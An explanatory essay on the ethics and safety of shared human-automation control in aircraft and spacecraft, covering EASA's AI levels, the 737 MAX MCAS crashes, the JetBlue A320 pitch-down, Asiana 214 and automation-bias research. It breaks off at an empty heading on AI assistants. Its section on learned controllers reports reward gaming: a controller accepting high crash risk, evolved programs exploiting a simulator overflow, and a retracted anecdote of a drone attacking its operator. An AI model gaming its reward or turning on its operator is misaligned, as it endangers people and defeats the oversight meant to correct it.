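# Ethics and safety of human-machine teaming in aircraft and spacecraft

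## What human-machine teaming means in flight

In human-machine teaming, people and automation share a task, and each can affect what the other does. In aviation and spaceflight, the people are pilots, astronauts and operators who control vehicles from the ground. The automation ranges from the autopilot, which has held headings and altitudes for pilots for about a century, to experimental programs that learn to fly by trial and error. Engineers and psychologists have studied such teams for decades, but the subject also concerns ethics and law because a team's failure can kill passengers who had no say in its design.

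An ordinary airline flight already depends on this kind of sharing. One pilot, the pilot flying, directs the aircraft's path, while the other, the pilot monitoring, handles the radio and checklists and watches for mistakes. Before departure they load the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds into the flight management system, a computer that stores the plan and predicts times, speeds and fuel. They check its figures against the airline's paperwork because the computer will use an entry even if it is wrong. A pilot then steers the aircraft to the runway by hand.

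During the take-off run, an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, usually holds the thrust the crew selected, while the pilot keeps the aircraft straight and lifts the nose. The pilot flying normally engages the autopilot within a few minutes of take-off, and from then on the crew mostly flies by choosing targets. For example, when a controller clears them to a new altitude, they dial it into a panel, and the autopilot and autothrottle make the aircraft climb to it and level off. Each choice also puts the automation in a mode, a setting that determines which goal it pursues and how it responds to inputs.

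In cruise, the autopilot follows the stored route for hours. The pilots compare the fuel with the plan, watch the weather radar, talk to controllers and decide whether to go round a storm. The flight management system calculates where to begin the descent, but the aircraft generally stays level until a pilot sets a lower altitude. On the approach, the pilots extend the flaps and landing gear while the autopilot tracks a radio beam towards the runway. At a set height, the pilots must either see enough of the runway to continue or climb away. If they continue, they usually disconnect the autopilot and land by hand. In thick fog, at a suitably equipped airport, the autopilot can land the aircraft while the pilots monitor it, ready to abandon the landing.

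Automation is any machine function that does work a person could do, whether engineers wrote its rules or a program learned them. Engineers wrote nearly all the rules used on that flight. A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and adjusts its parameters to increase its reward. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) list research uses that include drone racing, aircraft landing and spacecraft docking. They also note that although an engineer can read every number inside a neural network, the numbers interact in such complex ways that the network remains a black box to its user.

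Authority is the ability to decide and act without another team member's approval. In cruise, the autopilot has the authority to move the control surfaces, but on most airliners it cannot leave its altitude without the pilots' approval. Pilots can take authority back with an override, which cancels or replaces what the automation is doing.

Responsibility is the legal or moral duty to answer for an outcome, and flipping a switch in the cockpit does not transfer it. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines accountability so that whoever holds it must also be able to explain their aims, motivations and reasons. An autopilot cannot meet that definition, although it can hold authority in the plain sense above.

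### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers often describe the division of work between human and machine by the person's position relative to a decision loop. In this loop, a controller observes the vehicle's state, acts, and observes again.

With a human in the loop, the machine doesn't carry out an action until a person approves it. Suppose a controller offers a crew a shortcut. A pilot enters it, the flight management system shows the new route on the map as a provisional line, and the aircraft keeps to the old route until the pilot presses a key to accept. Hobbs and Li consider this arrangement suitable for separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory.

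A human on the loop supervises the machine as it acts. In cruise, the autopilot corrects the control surfaces far too often for pilots to approve each movement, so they follow its progress, change its targets and take over if they dislike what it is doing.

When the human is out of the loop, the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance. A spacecraft landing on Mars takes about seven minutes to descend from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. A radio signal often takes longer than that to reach Earth, so the spacecraft may have landed or crashed before controllers learn that the descent has begun. People choose the landing site and write the software beforehand, but they cannot intervene during the descent.

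These labels apply to individual decisions rather than whole vehicles, so one crew may be in the loop for its route and on the loop for its altitude at the same time. The labels also imply that the person supervises the machine. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter reverses these roles. The pilot flies while software compares the aircraft's path with the ground, and when a crash is imminent the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li treat the pilot here as the black box, the complex part whose workings nobody can verify, and the software as the simple part that checks it. They credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft after it entered the F-16 fleet in 2014. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and human-machine teaming raised hard questions about authority well before learned controllers were introduced.

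In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The agency asks for a workable role, with training, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover.

### Four functions and six levels

The loop labels treat a decision as one step. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four functions that a machine can perform, each matching a stage of human information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a low or high degree, independently of the others.

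When a crew approaches a line of thunderstorms, radar detects the rain, which is acquisition. Working out where the storms will be in twenty minutes, and how much fuel each detour would use, is analysis. Somebody must then choose a detour, and a person or machine must fly it. On most airliners, the machine does much of the detecting and flying, and the crew chooses the detour. Calling such an aircraft "highly automated" leaves out who makes that choice, which is what matters most to the question of authority.

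New products are moving into that middle ground. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a 2026 EASA competition, which helps crews organise information, compare options and see where they are uncertain. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A crew using such a system still chooses the detour, but must also judge the system's advice.

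EASA built its classification of AI systems on these four functions. It then added a measure of how far the person can direct, watch or stop the machine.

| AI level | What the system does | Person's authority | EASA's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports the acquisition or analysis of information | Full | Sorting or predicting information for the user |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends |
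| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; a person can step in when safety requires it | Limited, upon alerting | One operator overseeing a fleet of drones |
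| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | Not applicable | No person takes part in the operation |

EASA counts both level 1B and level 2A as full authority for the pilot because the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. But at level 1B nothing happens until the pilot selects an option, while at level 2A the system can carry on with a landing unless the pilot stops it. "Full" is a reasonable description of who may decide, but the table doesn't cover whether the pilot will notice a bad decision in time.

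At level 2B the system takes over some of the authority, and it and the pilot can redistribute tasks as they go, whereas at 2A the designers fix the division in advance. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. The two never have the same task at once. This collaboration requires a common picture of the situation, though EASA notes that software has no awareness, only a "situation representation", which is a store of processed data.

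Authority passes to the machine at level 3. At level 2, the person can intervene in every decision or action. At level 3A, the drone operator intervenes only when safety requires it, and at level 3B there is nobody to intervene.

The scheme has limits that are easy to miss:

- It covers only systems that contain machine learning. A conventional autopilot has no AI level, even though it and its pilots form a team in the ordinary sense. EASA reserves the phrase "human-AI teaming" for level 2.
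- The level does not change during a flight. It reflects the highest capability of the system, and a manufacturer in doubt must assume the higher level. Modes, by contrast, can change from minute to minute.

EASA is also still expanding the classification. Its conference paper lists a level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with the user or being linked to a decision. The 2024 concept paper gave guidance only for levels 1 and 2 and left out reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) published a draft in June that adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. The requirements EASA would set at each level are a matter of certification, separate from the classification.

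### Safe, trusted and ethical use

A level describes how much authority a system has, but not whether anyone should use it. Hobbs and Li distinguish safety, trust and ethics, which engineers and officials often conflate when they discuss that question. They define safety as freedom from harm during operations, and trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability in an uncertain situation. Their working definition of ethics is the rules that societies and cultures create for the moral and just use of technology. On their account, a use of a system can be safe, trusted or ethical without being either of the other two.

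The use of a machine can be safe without being trusted or ethical. For example, suppose an airline installs a landing aid that works very well, and nobody comes to harm. A camera in the aid secretly films the pilots' faces, and the airline uses the footage to decide whom to dismiss. The crews find out and keep using the aid only because company rules require it.

Suppose an automated route adviser has given good advice on five hundred flights, so its crews follow it without hesitation. Its training data contained no examples of volcanic ash, and the manufacturer has knowingly concealed this to protect its sales. Although the crews trust the adviser, using it is unsafe and unethical.

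A use that is ethical but neither safe nor trusted is harder to picture, because exposing people to danger is normally unethical in itself. An air ambulance service might come close. It has one learned landing aid for reaching a remote clinic in snow, and the aid sometimes misjudges the ground. The service tells the crew and the patient about this flaw, and both agree to go. Without the flight, the patient will die. The crew does not trust the aid and watches it all the way down. Most people would call that flight dangerous but permissible, though only because of the consent and the lack of an alternative. Ethics and safety can therefore be separated, but less easily than either can be separated from trust.

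Hobbs and Li go further and treat safety, trust and ethics as properties of how a team uses a system, not of the system alone. They write that it is feasible to design for safe, trusted and ethical use, though designing a safe, trusted or ethical AI may be practically impossible. This is persuasive for trust, which is an attitude of the crew, and for ethics, since the camera in the landing aid becomes unethical through what the airline does with it. The case is weaker for safety, because civil aviation sets numerical targets for equipment before any crew uses it. Hobbs and Li themselves cite a rate of catastrophic faults on the order of one in a billion for aircraft electronics. Still, such figures depend on assumed conditions of use, and equipment that meets its target with a trained crew may be dangerous with a crew that has never heard of it.

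Hobbs and Li's definition of ethics is more problematic because, if the rules come from societies, someone has to decide which society's rules apply on a flight between two countries. They answer that an algorithm should share the ethical boundaries of its users, and they suggest polling users during development where practical. But the users of a cockpit system are its pilots, so a poll would leave out passengers and people under the flight path, who are also exposed to the system's failures.

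Four ethical questions therefore come up wherever people and automation share control of a vehicle: who bears the risk, who may decide, who is told how the system behaves, and who is accountable for the outcome. These are often different people. A pilot in the cockpit shares the passengers' physical danger, while an operator on the ground does not, and the designer mainly risks money and reputation. In the invented route adviser case, the crew was allowed to refuse the system's advice, but only the manufacturer knew the reason to refuse it. In the descent EASA describes, the system controls the speed, but EASA holds the pilot accountable for it, as it does throughout level 2.

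## How automation comes to act against the crew's intent

Automation that acts against a crew's intent is usually working as designed, but in a situation where the design produces a result the crew doesn't want.

Automation can act against the crew's intent in at least four ways. A sensor or memory cell can supply false data, which the automation treats as true. The designers can make a wrong assumption, for instance about how quickly pilots will react to a fault. The crew can misread the automation's mode and expect it to behave differently than it does. A learned controller can score well on the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they meant. These causes can combine, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved both false data and wrong assumptions.

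### False data: the A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising on autopilot in smooth air at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's accident investigators, the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US investigation records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

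The suspected cause was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which converts commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which identified one of the aircraft's two ELACs as the cause. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines attributed this vulnerability to ELACs running software version L104.

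Dewi Daniels, who writes on software safety, describes the mechanism as a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle flips a binary digit in a computer's memory or processor. One flipped digit can change a value greatly. In eight-digit binary, 1 is 00000001, and flipping the first digit gives 10000001, which is 129. If that number represented the position of a control surface, the computer would act on a value that no sensor had measured.

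European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December Airbus counted fewer than 100 still to be modified. The fix for newer aircraft was essentially to reverse a recent software update, while older ones needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) put the labour cost at $255 per aircraft. It said the work was urgent because, in the worst case, the elevators could move without being commanded and load the aircraft beyond its structural strength.

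Nobody has yet proved that radiation caused the JetBlue event. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, said that solar radiation that day was normal and far too weak to affect the aircraft, and suggested a cosmic ray instead, Asianet Newsable reported. Either kind of particle could flip a digit, but keeping aircraft away from solar storms would do little to protect them from cosmic rays. The French notice mentions neither and says only that the pitch-down probably occurred during an ELAC switchover. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor".

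If Airbus is right, the autopilot was doing what the crew intended throughout, and the fault was in a computer that carried out commands from both. The autopilot stayed engaged and brought the aircraft back. Bad data is harder to contain when it reaches a function that can override the pilots, such as envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

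The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. During development, Boeing found that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was meant to improve handling and reduce the pitch-up tendency, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

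Pilots also adjust the stabiliser, using switches on the control wheel, to trim the aircraft, or set it to hold its attitude without a constant push or pull on the control column. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, a pilot pulling on the column may not be able to overcome it.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. That version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and it needed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force to activate. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force requirement from the low-speed version. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading from a single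 sensor could now activate it.

MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Lowering the nose would reduce the angle measured by a working sensor and end the process, but a sensor stuck at a high reading would keep it going. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser more than 2.5 degrees in total.

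### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a 737 MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Bellamy (2019) reported from the Indonesian investigation that the sensor was improperly aligned. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that drives the stabiliser. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta.

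The aircraft flew again the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew, who got the same warnings. They too countered MCAS with their trim switches. Extending the flaps stopped it for almost two minutes, though nothing suggests they knew why. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew never used the cutout switches and did not fully counter the last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

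On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The captain partly countered the first MCAS movement and fully countered the second, and the crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. By then the stabiliser was so far nose-down that the pilots had to keep pulling on their columns to stay level. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it wasn't working. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief trim commands from the pilots, which suggests that they had turned the electric trim motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two accidents to 346.

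Investigators still disagree about why the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft failed. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The cause matters for maintenance and manufacturing, but both sides accept that false data activated MCAS.

### The assumption about pilots

During certification, manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs against it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", meaning that it should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. A "catastrophic" rating would have made reliance on one sensor very hard to justify, because the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

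The lower rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the uncommanded movement, counter it with the normal controls, and trim away the extra force at once. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. Airline Ratings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming a response within three seconds, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

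Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to an MCAS activation. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the test pilots felt the column force change and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so there was no stick shaker and no warning that speeds or altitudes disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to an MCAS activation regardless of cause. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off warnings, each indicating a different problem with its own checklist. Boeing repeated its assessment after expanding MCAS in 2016 and left the rating unchanged.

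None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, described a gap between the certification assumptions and what crews faced when several alarms sounded together. The agency's report shows that Boeing had tested an easier emergency than the one its software could create. Because the agency was working from preliminary accident reports and did not analyse the pilots' performance, readers cannot tell from the report how much better another crew might have done. The agency asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could trigger before relying on pilots to correct the fault.

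Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor, maintenance, and the handling of the emergency. The false sensor reading started the sequence, but the design assumptions explain why there were so few safeguards to prevent one bad sensor from leading to a crash.

### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than a small margin. It now activates only once for each high-angle event. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that a pilot can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The FAA required revised checklists and new pilot training, including time in a simulator.

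These changes reduce the damage that false data or a slow response can do, but pilots must still fly the aircraft and sort out the other warnings when a sensor fails. When EASA approved the aircraft in January 2021, Boeing agreed to later make the aircraft's systems more resilient to sensor failures.

### What Boeing owed pilots and passengers

Before the first 737 MAX crash, pilots had no reason to know that MCAS existed. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes the head of the Indonesian committee saying that neither the flight manual nor crew training included MCAS.

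There is a reasonable argument for leaving some software out of a manual. Pilots cannot learn every function on an airliner, and in an emergency they need a procedure more than an explanation. Boeing held that the runaway stabiliser procedure covered unwanted stabiliser movement from any cause. The flight from Denpasar gives this some support, since its crew had not heard of MCAS but used the cutout switches and landed safely.

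MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, or until the pilots used their trim switches, and then started again, whereas in a simple runaway the stabiliser keeps moving. The Denpasar crew needed several cycles to recognise the problem, and not knowing about MCAS also limited what they could pass on. They reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes to an engineer, but KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian final report, found that their log entry left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. Although they could have recorded both without knowing about MCAS, a crew that knew of it could have named the fault, which would have given the engineers a reason to examine the sensor.

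A stronger reason for disclosure is that Boeing's safety case counted the pilots' quick reaction as the protection against an MCAS failure, which helped to justify the single sensor. Anyone who serves as the safeguard for a function needs to know what triggers it, what its failure looks like, and how to stop it. The pilots formally had full authority over MCAS because they could cut it off at any time, but the Lion Air crews had to discover what they were overriding while they were doing it.

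Boeing also owed the FAA a full account, because the agency decides how much training pilots need. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The Phnom Penh Post reported that one of them wrote in a 2016 message that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. Boeing said that the simulator's software was still under test, which may explain the behaviour but not why the pilots didn't tell the FAA about the extension. The company had a commercial reason to keep training short. A US House of Representatives inquiry reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX.

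Disclosure would not have been enough by itself. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to describe the repeated nose-down trim in the flight manual and to tell pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. A manufacturer should tell pilots about a dangerous function it knows of, but a warning does not meet its duty to passengers if it could have designed the hazard out.

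Boeing's duty to passengers is less clear. Telling them about MCAS would have helped almost none of them, because passengers cannot assess a trim function and rarely choose their aircraft. They rely on the manufacturer, the regulator and the crew to judge the risk, so Boeing's main duty to them was to be honest with the FAA and with pilots.

In December 2018, between the two MAX accidents, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing. People boarding Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore bore a risk that the FAA had estimated but not disclosed. If the FAA had published the estimate, some passengers would have chosen another flight, and pilots and airlines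 could certainly have used the information, though the figure was rough and might have frightened people who could not interpret it. The FAA's first duty was to act on the estimate, but if it chose to let the flights continue, it should have disclosed the risk it was accepting on passengers' behalf.

Disclosure after the JetBlue event was much faster. Airbus publicly described the suspected fault within a month, while the investigation was still open and nobody had died. There is now a dispute over whether passengers should have been told sooner. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, alleging that the airline already knew of problems with the ELACs. No court has ruled on the claim.

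### A mode the crew misread: Asiana 214

Automation can also surprise pilots even when it has good data and does what its manual describes. Mode confusion occurs when a crew is wrong about which mode is active or what it will do.

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying was new to the 777 and had an instructor beside him. The radio beam that normally guides an aircraft's descent to that runway was out of service, so he had to judge the descent largely by eye. The aircraft was too high, and he wanted to descend faster and have the autothrottle keep the speed from falling below the 137 knots the pilots had selected.

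The captain chose a mode called flight level change to descend. In this mode, the automation flies to the altitude the crew has set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet, the height they would need if they abandoned the landing. Because the aircraft was below that height, the autopilot began to climb and the autothrottle added power. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

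This stopped the climb, but it also put the autothrottle into a mode called "hold", in which it stays switched on but no longer moves the levers. They remain where the pilot leaves them, so that the pilot can set the power by hand without a motor pushing back. The 777 also has a function that can engage the autothrottle when the speed falls too low, but it did not work in hold mode. "HOLD" appeared on the pilots' displays, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit acted on it.

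With the engines at idle, the speed fell to about 103 knots, 34 knots below the target. The crew tried to abandon the landing only when the aircraft was below 100 feet. Its tail struck the seawall in front of the runway and broke off, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The NTSB's 2014 report on Asiana Flight 214 attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly, and abandoned the landing too late. It also listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and said that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described them inadequately. Both findings seem right. Two pilots on an approach should notice a loss of 34 knots, whatever the automation is doing. But a captain who sees that the autothrottle is on could easily assume it is controlling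 the speed, and an FAA test pilot had already objected to similar autothrottle behaviour on the Boeing 787 in 2010.

On the 737 MAX, MCAS was missing from the manual and did not appear on the displays. At San Francisco, the display showed the mode, but the captain could not tell from its name that nothing was protecting his speed.

### A learned controller that meets the wrong goal

The engineers who wrote MCAS and the 777's autothrottle specified how each would respond, so an investigator could trace the behaviour back to a rule. In reinforcement learning, engineers instead write a reward function, a formula that awards points for outcomes. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what earns points and what the designers want, and it can lead even a reliable controller to do the wrong thing consistently. Hobbs and Li class this as a problem of specification, which they separate from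 robustness, or whether a system behaves reliably across a wide range of conditions.

Suppose engineers train a program to land a small aircraft. They award 100 points for a landing and deduct 100 for a crash. To save fuel, they also deduct one point for every ten seconds in the air. They want the program to abandon any approach that starts to go wrong, and they assume the penalty for crashing will teach it to do so.

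Now the aircraft meets a gusty crosswind close to the runway. Abandoning the approach and trying again takes ten minutes, which costs 60 points. If the second attempt is safe, the program earns 100 − 60 = 40 points. If it continues instead, with a probability *p* of crashing, its average score is

100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 100 − 200*p*.

Continuing the landing scores better when 100 − 200*p* is greater than 40, so when *p*, the probability of a crash, is below 0.3. A program that maximises its reward will therefore attempt the landing even with a 29% chance of crashing. No pilot would accept that risk, and the engineers never meant to allow it. More training would only make the program better at finding this policy.

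The engineers could raise the penalty for a crash to a million points. The program would then abandon the approach at any crash risk above about 6 in 100,000, which is much closer to what they wanted. But the reward would still include no penalty for landing hard enough to injure a passenger or for forcing another aircraft to turn away, so the program could accept either to save a few seconds of flight time. The supervising pilot would probably discover this only when the program did something alarming near the ground.

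In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a London conference about a simulated drone that attacked its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying targets. He later said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, not a simulation the Air Force had run.

In the 1990s, Robert Feldt, a Swedish computer scientist, used simulated evolution, a trial-and-error method, to develop programs that would brake a landing aircraft with a cable. The score penalised excessive force on the aircraft. Some programs applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero. They therefore received excellent scores for a manoeuvre that would have destroyed a real aircraft. Feldt could discover this only by examining what the programs did, because it was not visible in the scores.

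## What monitoring automation does to pilots

Many automated functions are safe only if a pilot notices when they go wrong. But a pilot who has watched a machine work correctly on hundreds of flights has difficulty noticing when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, mainly in the context of industrial plants but with some examples from the flight deck.

She argued that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Whoever takes over probably faces something unusual and so needs more skill than normal, but has had less practice because the automation does the routine work. That person also starts without a clear picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in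 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture.

Monitoring automation is also difficult. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects. In February 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot held the wings roughly level while the speed fell. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dropped about 30,000 feet before he regained control, but everyone survived.

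Bainbridge concluded that designers had given the human monitor an impossible task. Later experiments support much of her argument, but how well people monitor also depends heavily on what else they have to do.

### Vigilance and complacency

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets. He asked servicemen to watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each half-hour after that, a decline psychologists call vigilance loss.

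Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. That is slightly too strong, since Mackworth's participants still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end, but a safeguard that misses one event in four is weak protection against a crash. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) called cockpit monitoring a classic vigilance task and warned that fatigue and disrupted body clocks make it harder. Bainbridge also doubted a traditional remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

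Pilots usually have other tasks to do while they monitor automation, however. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to fly a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

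After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability had become much worse at catching its failures. They caught about a third of them, while people whose automation varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. But when monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the automation was.

This failure to check automation that seems to be working is usually called complacency, though the word wrongly suggests laziness. The participants had other work to do and shifted their attention away from the task that seemed to need it least, which is sensible as long as the automation works. Adding tasks to keep a bored pilot busy could therefore make the monitoring worse.

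The automation in this experiment missed malfunctions far more often than airliner equipment does, so participants had more reminders to stay alert than a pilot gets in months of flying. But airline pilots have training, loud alarms and a colleague in the next seat. The experiment shows that people monitor automation less closely when it seems reliable, but the percentages it found do not apply to airliners.

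### Following automation that is wrong

Pilots who become complacent while monitoring automation overlook failures. Pilots can also act on a false message even when better evidence is in front of them. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied both mistakes as automation bias, which they defined as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Pilots make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it. They make a commission error when they follow the automation without checking, or despite evidence against it.

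In one study, 25 airline pilots flew simulated flights in a cockpit with computerised displays. Some of the automation's failures were silent, such as a new altitude that did not load properly, and the pilots missed about half of these. Later, a message warned of an engine fire while the engine's readings stayed normal. Every pilot who faced the false warning shut the engine down, although the group had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

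Some of this was probably caution, because ignoring a real fire is far worse than shutting down a healthy engine. But caution doesn't explain why about two-thirds of the pilots remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there. A pilot who misremembers the evidence cannot learn much from the mistake, and an investigator who relies on the pilot's account may conclude that the instruments were at fault.

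The experimenters also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Mosier and colleagues did find that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is weak evidence that making pilots feel more accountable would help, because careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. The lack of effect from telling pilots they were accountable also suggests that an airline cannot make them feel accountable just by saying so.

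Linda Skitka, a psychologist on the same team, then compared people with and without an automated aid in an experiment she described for NASA in *Automation*. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, followed a map and watched gauges. Half had an aid that told them about events needing a response. It missed six of 100 events, and students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, the students using it followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right and the aid was not.

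Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid made more correct responses than those without it (88.67 against 83.68). The aid reduced their errors overall but made them much worse at the few events it got wrong. An airline that looked only at the total could reasonably call the aid a success and miss this weakness.

In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found that the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds. This should worry anyone who counts two pilots as two independent checks, but the test did not closely resemble work in a cockpit. The "co-pilots" were students who had multiplication problems to do at the same time, and they had not been trained, as airline crews are, to challenge each other.

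#### AI assistants

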